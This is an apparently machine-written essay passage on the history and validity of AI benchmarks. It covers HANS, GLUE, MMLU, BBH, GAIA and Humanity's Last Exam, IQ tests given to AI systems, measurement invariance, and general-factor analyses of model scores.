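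All three rules often give the right answer in ordinary data, because a sentence that repeats another's words usually follows from it. So MNLI scores couldn't show whether a model had learned these rules or how to judge whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to separate the two. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, 10,000 for each rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

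"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which got about 84% of the MNLI test right. On HANS sentence pairs that share words but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, the models were right less than 10% of the time in most cases. Models that were merely confused would have gotten about half right, so these models were consistently applying a wrong rule. A year earlier, the GLUE paper had reported that its own models predicted "implies" too often, and suggested that overlapping words might be the reason.

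When McCoy and colleagues added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did far better. Much of the problem was therefore in the MNLI training data, and HANS does not show that such models were incapable of learning the difference. Larger models soon improved on BERT's result, and the leading models of 2026 have no trouble with such sentences. The method is still useful. Researchers can look for a simpler explanation for a high score, then build a test on which that explanation and the real ability predict different answers.

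### Two criticisms from 2021

Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint about wishful names from programs to benchmarks. She wrote that researchers name benchmarks "after the skills we hope they test", citing SQuAD, GLUE and the reading-comprehension dataset RACE. Machines had exceeded the measured human score on all three, and given the benchmarks' names, it was no surprise that journalists concluded machines could read. She argued that the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and that many could be passed with shortcuts.

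The names were probably not the only cause. SQuAD's name mentions question answering, which fairly describes the task, but researchers' talk of reading comprehension and the phrase "human performance" suggested a broader ability. GLUE is a clearer case because its name includes the words "General Language Understanding". Mitchell cites headlines as evidence, not an experiment in which people see the same result under different names. Still, newspapers probably would not have covered the January 2018 result if it had been described accurately, as a computer highlighting answers in Wikipedia slightly more consistently than crowdworkers.

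She also thought that machines in 2021 were still far from having the general abilities the benchmarks were named after. Much of that judgement is now out of date because systems have improved. Her argument about names still holds, because a test that gave poor evidence of understanding in 2019 doesn't give better evidence when later systems are more capable.

Raji and colleagues objected to the idea of a general benchmark. Their paper takes its title from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold an odd assortment of things, including a room for carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argued that GLUE and ImageNet were likewise presented as general but covered only a limited and arbitrary selection.

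A real test of understanding would cover the skills that understanding requires, but GLUE had no proper treatment of negation in its main tasks, or of pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. GLUE also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of English is relatively self-contained, but there is no limit to the facts about the world that a text might depend on, so no fixed collection of sentences can cover them.

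"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021) argued that calling a benchmark "general" obscures where its data came from. GLUE tests English, and mostly American English, but people describe the result as language understanding. The paper's best figures are for ImageNet, an image dataset. In one version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. An average score on such data can conceal poor results for people or places that the data barely includes.

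Last, they objected to how researchers and companies use the scores. A leaderboard rewards small gains on whatever the benchmark contains, and can lead a whole field to focus on it. Companies then quote the scores in marketing, presenting a comparison of research methods as a promise about a product. Their examples included Microsoft's sentence about DeBERTa and the Chinese company Baidu, which had cheated on ImageNet to support its product claims.

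The argument about task choice is the most damaging to GLUE's name, but Raji and colleagues take it too far when they conclude that no dataset could measure a general ability. Every test is limited, and a driving test on a few well-chosen streets can still indicate how someone will drive on others. GLUE's problem was that nobody had defined the range of abilities that its nine tasks sampled. Raji and colleagues would rather keep benchmarks for specific, well-described jobs and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or designing test items systematically, though the latter is close to building a better benchmark.

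### Transfer as a testable aim

GLUE has a good defense, and Raji and colleagues concede part of it. People who know a language can use it for any task, so it makes sense to ask whether what a machine learns in one task helps it in another. GLUE was designed to detect this specific kind of generality, which researchers call transfer. Some of its tasks had so few training examples that a system could hardly do well on them without knowledge learned elsewhere.

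Systems that also learned from other text or tasks scored higher on GLUE. A strong baseline whose pretraining (prior training on large amounts of unlabelled text) covered only single words scored 63.7. A system using ELMo, an early pretrained model, scored 66.5, OpenAI's first GPT model 72.8, and BERT 80.2. On RTE, a GLUE task with only 2,500 training examples, BERT scored 70.1, while BigBird, a variant trained on several GLUE tasks together, including the much larger and closely related MNLI, scored 85.1.

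However, "general" described the method more than the finished system. GLUE allowed a separate model for every task, and the SuperGLUE paper trained a separate copy of BERT for each of its tasks. A high score could therefore come from a set of specialized models built from the same original model. A competing benchmark called decaNLP turned ten tasks into question answering and prohibited parts built for a single task, so one system had to do all ten. The GLUE paper called that goal more ambitious but less immediately practical. That was probably right in 2018, but decaNLP's rule was closer to what most people would mean by "general".

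The other half of the reply is that this line of work did produce general-purpose systems. GPT's developers had used GLUE to demonstrate their method, and GPT's successors are now among the most widely used AI systems in the world. Stuart Dreyfus's joke about the tree-climbing monkey fits Deep Blue much better than pretrained language models, because training on text carried over to many other tasks. So it was reasonable for Microsoft's researchers to think that pretraining was a step toward something more general.

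A high SuperGLUE score was weak evidence of general ability, as GPT-3 showed. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE without training it on the tasks, giving it only 32 examples of each in its input. It averaged 71.8, slightly above the original BERT baseline, while the best specially trained system scored 89.0. This made GPT-3 mediocre by SuperGLUE's ranking, which did not reflect its ability to write stories, translate and attempt tasks that nobody had prepared it for. MMLU, a collection of exam questions published the same year, tested models the way OpenAI had tested GPT-3, with a few examples at most.

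## How exam-style question sets came to be called measures of general intelligence, 2020–2025

### MMLU and its 57 subjects

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, marketing and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman drives past a sign forbidding salesmen, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The model must choose which of four answers correctly explains whether he can recover damages.

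Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that their test measured "multitask accuracy" and "knowledge acquired during pretraining". The second phrase fits because the model gets no training on the subject beforehand, only up to five sample questions with answers before each new question, so it has to rely mostly on what it learned earlier. Its answer is whichever letter, A to D, it gives the highest probability. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

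Elsewhere the same researchers made larger claims. They criticized GLUE and SuperGLUE for testing linguistic skills more than "overall language understanding", and wrote that MMLU measured the understanding of "arbitrary real-world" text. They also said that science and mathematics subjects require "fluid intelligence", psychologists' term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. But they did not present MMLU as a measure of general intelligence, and they used it largely to find gaps in what models could do. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did better in college medicine than in elementary mathematics.

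The 89.8% figure for expert-level accuracy, which later papers quoted, was partly guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where they could find it (about 87% for medical licensing) and made "an educated guess" for the other exams. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%.

### BIG-bench and the tasks that models failed

BIG-bench (2022) is short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. The name was ambitious because the imitation game was Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for testing a machine by its conversation. The benchmark had 204 tasks, on subjects from linguistics to chemistry and social behaviour, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). The best models soon beat the average human rater on 65% of the tasks.

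Researchers then made a harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), mostly by removing tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they removed tasks with more than three subtasks, tasks with fewer than 103 examples, tasks without human scores, and tasks that a computer could not mark by multiple choice or exact match. Finally, they removed every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. That left 23 tasks, including working out dates, spotting formal fallacies and deciding whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true.

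The 23 tasks were therefore all convenient to score, and the models of 2022 did badly on all of them. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) described them as especially challenging tasks "designed to assess the advanced reasoning, understanding and problem-solving capabilities" of language models. Some may have been designed for that purpose, but none of these abilities was among the selection criteria.

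### AGI in the titles of 2023

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a group at Microsoft put AGI into a benchmark's name. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions in 20 tasks from exams for people, including the American SAT, the Chinese college entrance exam and tests for lawyers and civil servants. The group claimed to evaluate the "general abilities" of models, and the paper's first sentence connects this with the pursuit of AGI. They argued that these exams are recognized standards of human ability because millions of people take them. However, they left out essays and all other questions that a computer could not mark, and they took much of the material from existing AI datasets.

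Two more benchmarks in November 2023 referred to a scale of AGI that Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had just proposed. The scale's third level, Expert AGI, means performing at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks.

In *MMMU* (2023), Yue, Ni and colleagues reasoned that college exams test skilled adults and are therefore a natural place to start measuring Expert AGI. They collected about 11,500 questions with pictures, such as charts, sheet music and chemical structures, in 30 subjects. They left out law and linguistics because too few questions in those subjects involve pictures. Their human experts were 90 college seniors, who answered questions in their own subjects and could consult textbooks. The weakest group of seniors scored 76.2% and the strongest 88.6%, while Google's Gemini Ultra scored 59%.

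Although the paper's subtitle includes "Expert AGI", Yue and colleagues warned that MMMU is not a sufficient test for it, since nobody knows what score corresponds to the 90th percentile and an AGI would have to do more than sit exams. They did think a high score should be *necessary*, so a low score would count against a claim to Expert AGI. This seems a sensible position.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) took nearly the opposite approach. Its benchmark for "General AI Assistants" has 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious. One asks for the enrollment in a clinical trial on acne, listed on a US government website. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. People took about 6 to 17 minutes per question and got 92% right, while GPT-4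 with plugins got 15%.

Mialon and colleagues suggested that the arrival of AGI depends on a system being as robust as an average person on questions like those in GAIA. They wrote that a system able to solve GAIA would "arguably be a competent General AI", which is one level below Expert on the DeepMind scale. This claim is stronger than the one for MMMU, because it means that solving the test is roughly sufficient for general AI. It is also hard to defend, because the test is in English and requires no interaction with websites beyond clicking.

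In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, an exam-style test, far above untrained people, but did far worse than people on GAIA, a test of practical tasks. Researchers had linked both kinds of test to general AI. Either at least one of them was a poor guide to general ability, or the term covers several abilities that a single test cannot measure.

### How later papers redescribed earlier tests

In late 2023, Yue and colleagues proposed "college-level exams" as a way to measure Expert AGI, a level on the DeepMind scale, and wrote that MMLU and AGIEval had "successfully adopted" this strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues had not given MMLU that purpose, and the DeepMind scale did not exist when they wrote their paper.

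Five of MMMU's creators also worked on *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed 5,886 questions that were too easy for small models, added problems from other science and mathematics collections, and increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. The new test has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas. In the introduction, they described the goal of AI development as "expert-level intelligence", meaning performance matching the top 10% of skilled adults on diverse tasks. In the next paragraph they wrote, "There are multiple popular benchmarks used to measure such general intelligence." Their examples were AGIEval, BBH, MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to the later ARC-AGI puzzles.

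A few lines later, they complained that MMLU's questions were mostly "knowledge-driven without requiring too much reasoning". If that is right, MMLU was a poor measure of general intelligence by almost any definition. They probably used the first description to explain why MMLU mattered and the second to explain why it needed replacing.

There is better evidence that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than MMLU. GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro rose by 19% when it wrote out its steps before answering, whereas writing out steps slightly lowered models' scores on MMLU. This result supports a claim about multi-step problems in academic subjects. Neither the title nor the abstract of the MMLU-Pro paper mentions general intelligence.

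Sühr and colleagues use the sentence from MMLU-Pro as a main example of how researchers' language has shifted. They say that the MMLU, BBH and ARC papers never claimed to measure general intelligence. This is correct for the MMLU paper, although it did claim to measure understanding. But Sühr and colleagues leave out AGIEval, the first example on the list, which did claim to test general abilities on the way to AGI.

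They also misquote the sentence slightly, dropping the word "used" to give "benchmarks to measure such general intelligence". The omission matters because Wang and colleagues were reporting how people used the benchmarks, whose creators may have had another purpose in mind. But Wang and colleagues accepted that use without question, so the criticism mostly holds.

The clearest case of a test being redescribed as a measure of general reasoning is BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) called BBH the "de facto standard for evaluating general reasoning" and considered it a good proxy for general reasoning because it tests so many skills. They listed eleven, including arithmetic, humour and an understanding of time, but they found these skills by studying BBH's 23 tasks, so the list would match the tasks whatever they were. To establish content validity,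 test makers would first define the range of general reasoning and then sample tasks from it.

Kazemi and colleagues described several weaknesses in BBH. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can do well on them by guessing. In a task about recognizing shapes from drawing instructions, the answer is "triangle" whenever the instructions contain three line commands. Most problems are short and need only a few steps of reasoning.

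BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaced each task in BIG-Bench Hard with a more difficult one. In one of the 23 new tasks, dancers repeatedly swap partners, and the model has to say who ends up with whom. Another asks it to sort words by an alphabet in which *r* and *p* have changed places. Its developers kept making the tasks harder until two reference models both scored below 70%. Longer true-or-false expressions did not help, because one model evaluated them with a line of Python. A high score on those expressions would have looked like skill at logic, even though the model had not done the logic itself. The developers therefore added statements in ordinary words that the model had to judge first.

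Some papers described the benchmarks without inflating them. *UL2* (2022), which introduced a Google language model, calls MMLU "a collection of 57 tasks". *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) compares MMMU to a "qualifying exam" in particular fields, a more modest description than MMMU's own subtitle. *AIOS* (2024) describes GAIA in terms of "fundamental capabilities essential for general intelligence", while *SCOPE* (2025) mentions only real-world tasks that need several capabilities.

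The claims did not grow steadily over time. The word "General" appeared in GLUE's name in 2018 but not in MMLU's in 2020. Although Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had the most dramatic name of the period, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Humanity's Last Exam* that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

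HLE has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts competing for $500,000 in prizes. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors had to test each question on leading models first, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions got that far, after more than 70,000 attempts. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering is one reason early scores were so low.

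The contact address in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) begins with "agibenchmark", so the team was still thinking about AGI. The paper also calls HLE "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version that *Nature* published in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, is more restrained. It drops HLE's name from the title and changes "the final" benchmark in the abstract to "an expert-level" one.

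### How MMLU weights chemistry and law

A measure of general intelligence has to combine results from different subjects, and somebody has to decide how much each subject counts. MMLU's overall score is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so a subject's weight depends on how many questions students collected for it. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions.

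Suppose one model gets 90% in chemistry and 50% in law, and another gets the reverse. Over these two subjects alone, the first model answers 0.9 × 303 + 0.5 × 1,763 questions correctly, which is about 1,154 out of 2,066, or 55.9%. The second answers 0.5 × 303 + 0.9 × 1,763 correctly, about 1,738, or 84.1%. Other ways of averaging give different results:

| What has equal weight | 90% in chemistry, 50% in law | 50% in chemistry, 90% in law |
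|---|---|---|
| Each question | 55.9% | 84.1% |
| Each of MMLU's tasks (two in chemistry, three in law) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Each of the two subjects | 70.0% | 70.0% |

On the full test of 14,079 questions, the effect is smaller. If the two models did equally well on everything else, the one that was better at law would lead by about four points. That is still a large lead, because most of the leading models scored between 86% and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues.

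A leaderboard can use any fixed rule for weighting subjects, as long as everyone knows what it is. Calling the result general intelligence implies that the weights reflect something about intelligence, but nobody has given a reason why law should count almost six times as much as chemistry. As Sühr and colleagues argue, a developer could raise a model's score by training it further on law, and it would be absurd to call the model more generally intelligent as a result. The weights would hardly matter if models that were good at one subject were always equally good at the others, but GPT-3's scores varied widely between subjects.

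For BBEH, Kazemi and colleagues use a better rule for testing generality, the harmonic mean of the task scores, which gives low scores more influence. The harmonic mean of 90 and 50 is 2 × 90 × 50 / (90 + 50), or about 64.3, compared with an ordinary average of 70. A model therefore cannot make up for failing one task by excelling at another. The best general-purpose model had an accuracy of 23.9% but a harmonic mean of 9.8%. For the best model specialized in reasoning, the figures were 54.2% and 44.8%.

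### Why the wording changed

Exam-style question sets came to be called measures of general intelligence partly because the systems they tested became more general. Models trained separately for each GLUE task gave way to single models, such as GPT-3, that could attempt questions on any subject. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this as a reason to build a different kind of test, one that could include many more subjects because it didn't need a large training set for every task. For example, fewer than 5,000 questions from the US multistate bar exam were available, too few for a model to learn the law from.

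A model that answers questions in 57 subjects without special training is more accurately called "general" than nine separately trained copies of BERT. Mialon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models "arguably open the way to general purpose systems", which was a reasonable view of the technology. The mistake was to apply the word "general" to the tests too, since a narrow exam remains narrow even when a general-purpose model takes it.

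Researchers most often gave saturation as their reason for making new benchmarks. MMLU replaced tests on which models had reached human level, MMLU-Pro and HLE were created because models scored highly on MMLU, and BBEH was created because they scored highly on BBH. This explains why the questions became harder, but a harder test doesn't need a grander description, as HLE shows. Saturation may have encouraged grander descriptions indirectly, because anyone proposing a replacement has a reason to emphasize the importance of the original. BBH, for example, seems more worth replacing when it is described as "the standard for evaluating general reasoning" than as 23 tasks that models failed in 2022. This is conjecture, but it would explain why Wang and colleagues praised and criticized MMLU in the same introduction.

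AGI's influence as a goal is easier to document, because several of the papers mention it. Zhong and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "inching closer" to AGI and hoped their benchmark would help. Yue and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities, wanted to monitor progress towards Expert AGI and took the term and its definition from Google DeepMind's scale. Wang and colleagues used the same definition seven months later. In these cases, one can see from the citations that academic benchmarks adopted a company's vocabulary.

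The release of GPT-4 fits the timing of the 2023 change better than company goals in general do. OpenAI had made AGI its stated mission years before benchmark papers adopted the term, so that goal alone does not explain the timing. Zhong and colleagues discuss GPT-4's abilities at length, but no one seems to have asked the researchers why they chose their wording.

Competition for attention is also a plausible explanation, but there is very little direct evidence for it. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the benchmark's working title was something like "The Last Stand", and the organizers changed it because the new name was less apocalyptic and suited an exam better. They evidently thought about how the name would sound, but the change made it milder and had nothing to do with a claim about general intelligence.

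### Scores in late 2026

Most of these tests no longer tell the best models apart. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by January 2025, when Phan and colleagues gave this as a reason for making HLE. By February 2025 they had also passed 90% on BBH, and companies were dropping it from their reports on new models. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o led with 72.6% in 2024, and the top models now score about 91%, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that tracks the succession of reasoning benchmarks. Scores are unlikely to reach 100%, because some of the answer keys are wrong. Experts reviewing the MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues wanted to reuse found 350 with incorrect answers.

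GAIA took longer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets it browse and use tools, on GAIA's 165 public questions. The best combination used Claude Opus 4 and scored 64.8%. One with an older Claude model scored 64.2%, one question fewer, for less than a fifth of the cost. Both were well below the 92% that people had scored, but these models are more than a year older than the current ones.

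Scores have risen fastest on HLE. At its launch in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. HLE's answer key also had problems. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and HLE's team partly confirmed this. In September 2026 the team released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%.

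## Human tests, combined indices and the general factor in AI scores, 2013–2026

### ConceptNet's verbal IQ

MMLU and AGIEval borrowed questions from human exams. Some researchers have instead given machines whole human tests and used the human scoring tables to convert the results into an IQ or a percentile. In 2013 a group in Chicago published two short papers titled "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the full account in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*.

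The system was ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that web users had supplied. It could not take the test on its own, so the researchers wrote almost 500 lines of code to turn each question into a database query. They used the verbal part of a standard IQ test for children aged four to seven. Each subtest is scaled so that children of a given age average 10, with a standard deviation of 3.

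| Subtest | What the child has to do | ConceptNet's score, if it is four |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Say what a word means | 13 |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 13 |
| Information | Answer factual questions, such as where to find a penguin | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Identify something from clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Explain things, such as why people shake hands | 7 |

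The standard verbal IQ combines the Vocabulary, Information and Word Reasoning subtests, and ConceptNet scored 100 when compared with four-year-olds. But the examiner may choose other combinations of three subtests, and these placed ConceptNet anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds. The researchers also had to choose which age group to compare it with. Its IQ was 88 compared with five-year-olds and 72 compared with seven-year-olds.

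ConceptNet made mistakes that a child would not make. One practice question described an animal that lives in Africa, is a big yellowish-brown cat and has a mane if it is male. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Its scores were also unstable in a way a child's would not be. A minor software update that added about 5% more concepts lowered its Similarities score from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations.

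Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that their results did *not* show that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, although the titles of 2013 had suggested that it did. They recommended children's IQ tests for comparing AI systems and finding their weaknesses. The five subtest scores serve that purpose well because they show that ConceptNet was good at definitions and bad at explanations, which the single IQ figure does not show.

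### GPT-4's exam results

In March 2023 OpenAI published a table of human exam results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, about the 10th percentile. On the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, GPT-4 was at about the 99th percentile in the verbal section but only the 54th in writing. It was between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which high-school students take, and below the 5th in programming contests on the website Codeforces. Sühr and colleagues note that the technical reports for Llama 3 and Claude 3 contained similar tables.

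GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam became the best-known result. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile came from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July, so they were weaker than the usual candidates. Compared with a recent July group, GPT-4's score of 298 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned the grading of the essays.

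GPT-4's percentile fell by more than 40 points while its score stayed the same. The lowest figure is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, because they have all passed the exam. But even this figure compares only exam scores, and the exam could measure something different in a model than in a person.

### Measurement invariance

Suppose GPT-4 and a law graduate both score 298. They are equally good at what the exam is meant to measure only if the exam works the same way for both of them. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues explain it with an equation for the score on a single question:

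*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ·*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *X*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *ξ* is the test-taker's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe. The intercept, *α*ᵢ, is the expected score of a test-taker whose trait level is zero. The loading, *λ*ᵢ, is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. Everything else that affects the answer, such as luck or a misread word, goes into *ε*ᵢ. A test is invariant if test-takers with the same *ξ* have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

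This can fail when the intercepts differ. Suppose the loading is 10 points for both people and models, but the intercept is 50 for people and 70 for models, perhaps because the models have seen similar questions in training. A model with a trait level of 0 then scores 70 on average, and a person needs a trait level of 2 to match it. The test still allows comparisons among models or among people, but it overstates models' trait levels relative to people's.

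A difference in the loadings between people and models is worse. Repeating a list of digits tests short-term memory in people, who have to keep the digits in mind. A language model can copy them from its input, so nearly every model might get full marks. The loading for models would then be close to zero, and the test would not measure their memory.

To check for invariance, researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts in each group from how answers to many questions vary together. Sühr and colleagues estimated the loadings for a personality test. Psychologists use one of its items, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about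 6%. The item's loading on neuroticism in those runs was almost the same, at 0.24.

This experiment is weaker than it looks, because all 100 runs used one model with the same instructions and differed only in random word choices. That is more like testing one person on 100 days than testing 100 people. The experiment still shows that researchers cannot assume the human loadings apply to a model, and Sühr and colleagues say that other ways of varying the responses, such as giving the model different personas, also failed to show invariance.

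Similar average scores would not show that a model answers a personality test as people do. On a test with answers from 1 to 5, people's averages are often near 3. A model that always picks the same answer also ends up near 3, because many statements are worded and scored in reverse.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without first testing for invariance. This requirement seems right for claims about traits, but unnecessary for a buyer who only needs a model to answer bar exam questions.

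### What a general factor is

Researchers can avoid human norms by studying how scores vary among AI models, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all the others, a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, can account for much of the variation.

Take ten tests on which every pair has a correlation of 0.7, and put each on a scale where its variance is 1. The total variance is then 10. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible. Because all the correlations are equal, it gives the ten tests equal weight, and its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. Its share of the total is

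(1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 73%.

The other nine components account for 3% each. In this example, the 73% share only restates the average correlation, though it may sound like a discovery about the structure of intelligence. If the correlations were 0.5, the share would be 55%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of *g*, the usual symbol for general intelligence. Psychometric *g* is a statistical pattern in test scores that is well established in people. Psychological *g* is a single mental capacity thought to cause that pattern, and psychologists still argue about whether it exists.

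Spearman attributed these correlations to a shared ability. If each of the ten tests correlates at 0.84 with one underlying ability and is otherwise unrelated to the rest, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any such ability. If the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements and each test draws on a random 700 of them, any two tests will share about 490 elements, and their correlation will again be about 490/700, or 0.7. The first component again accounts for 73% of the variance, although all ten tests share only about 28 elements. Later psychologists proposed another explanation, in which separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary.

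AI models also differ in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Models trained with more compute usually score better on every kind of test. If each test correlated 0.84 with compute and had nothing else in common with the others, the correlations between tests would again be 0.7.

Researchers therefore cannot tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right. Compute and general ability are also not strictly competing explanations, because more compute might improve scores by giving a model more general ability. Separating them requires other evidence, such as experiments that improve one skill and check whether unrelated skills improve too.

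### Factor studies of AI models, 2023–2026

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores on 22 tests, and it did the same for 88 systems on GLUE. Ilić called this "the discovery of g in language models". But 19 of the 22 tests were subjects from MMLU, all in the same multiple-choice format.

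Ilić also repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests, extracted a factor from each, and found that the two factors correlated 0.99 on average. This result is less informative than it seems because the tests in the main analysis had an average correlation of 0.84. For averages of ten such tests, a standard formula predicts a correlation of 10 × 0.84 / (1 + 9 × 0.84), or about 0.98, whatever the cause of the correlations.

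The next version, Ilić and Gignac's (2024) *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, was more cautious. They removed 85% of their initial 3,862 models, mostly because they were too similar to others. The scores of the remaining 591 models on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They called it "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because the tests were mostly verbal and none assessed spatial ability. They also left open whether it was merely general *achievement*, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

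Researchers have since found a strong first factor in several other collections of AI scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and 4,395 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for "artificial general creativity". *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, though the data supported up to three factors.

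| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor | What the researchers called it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% | General intelligence |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Artificial general ability |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | A proxy for model size |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | The G-factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | General capability |
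| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% | Creativity |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | A dominant capability axis |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns's 72%, for example, is a share of the variance the tasks have in common, while most of the others are shares of all the variance. Even so, researchers with similar statistics have chosen very different names.

"Creativity" is the most surprising of these names, since the factor could be general capability again. *AGC-Bench* tested this by removing the part of the scores that fluid reasoning could predict, and the factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance. Fluid reasoning, at least as the paper measured it, is therefore an unlikely explanation. But general capability also includes knowledge and language skills, so the test does not justify the name.

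### Is the factor just model size?

Kearns tested whether the general factor mostly reflects model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network). The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. If size were the whole explanation, the correlation would have fallen to about zero.

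Kearns nevertheless concludes that the factor is "illusory" and best explained as a proxy for size. The main evidence is a new model of the scores, in which size influences several abilities and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, the dominant factor split into two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a smaller one with 14%. But the thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, where the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the factor.

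Model size seems to explain part of the general factor. Parameter count also only partly determines training compute. Two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text, so some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from differences in training data.

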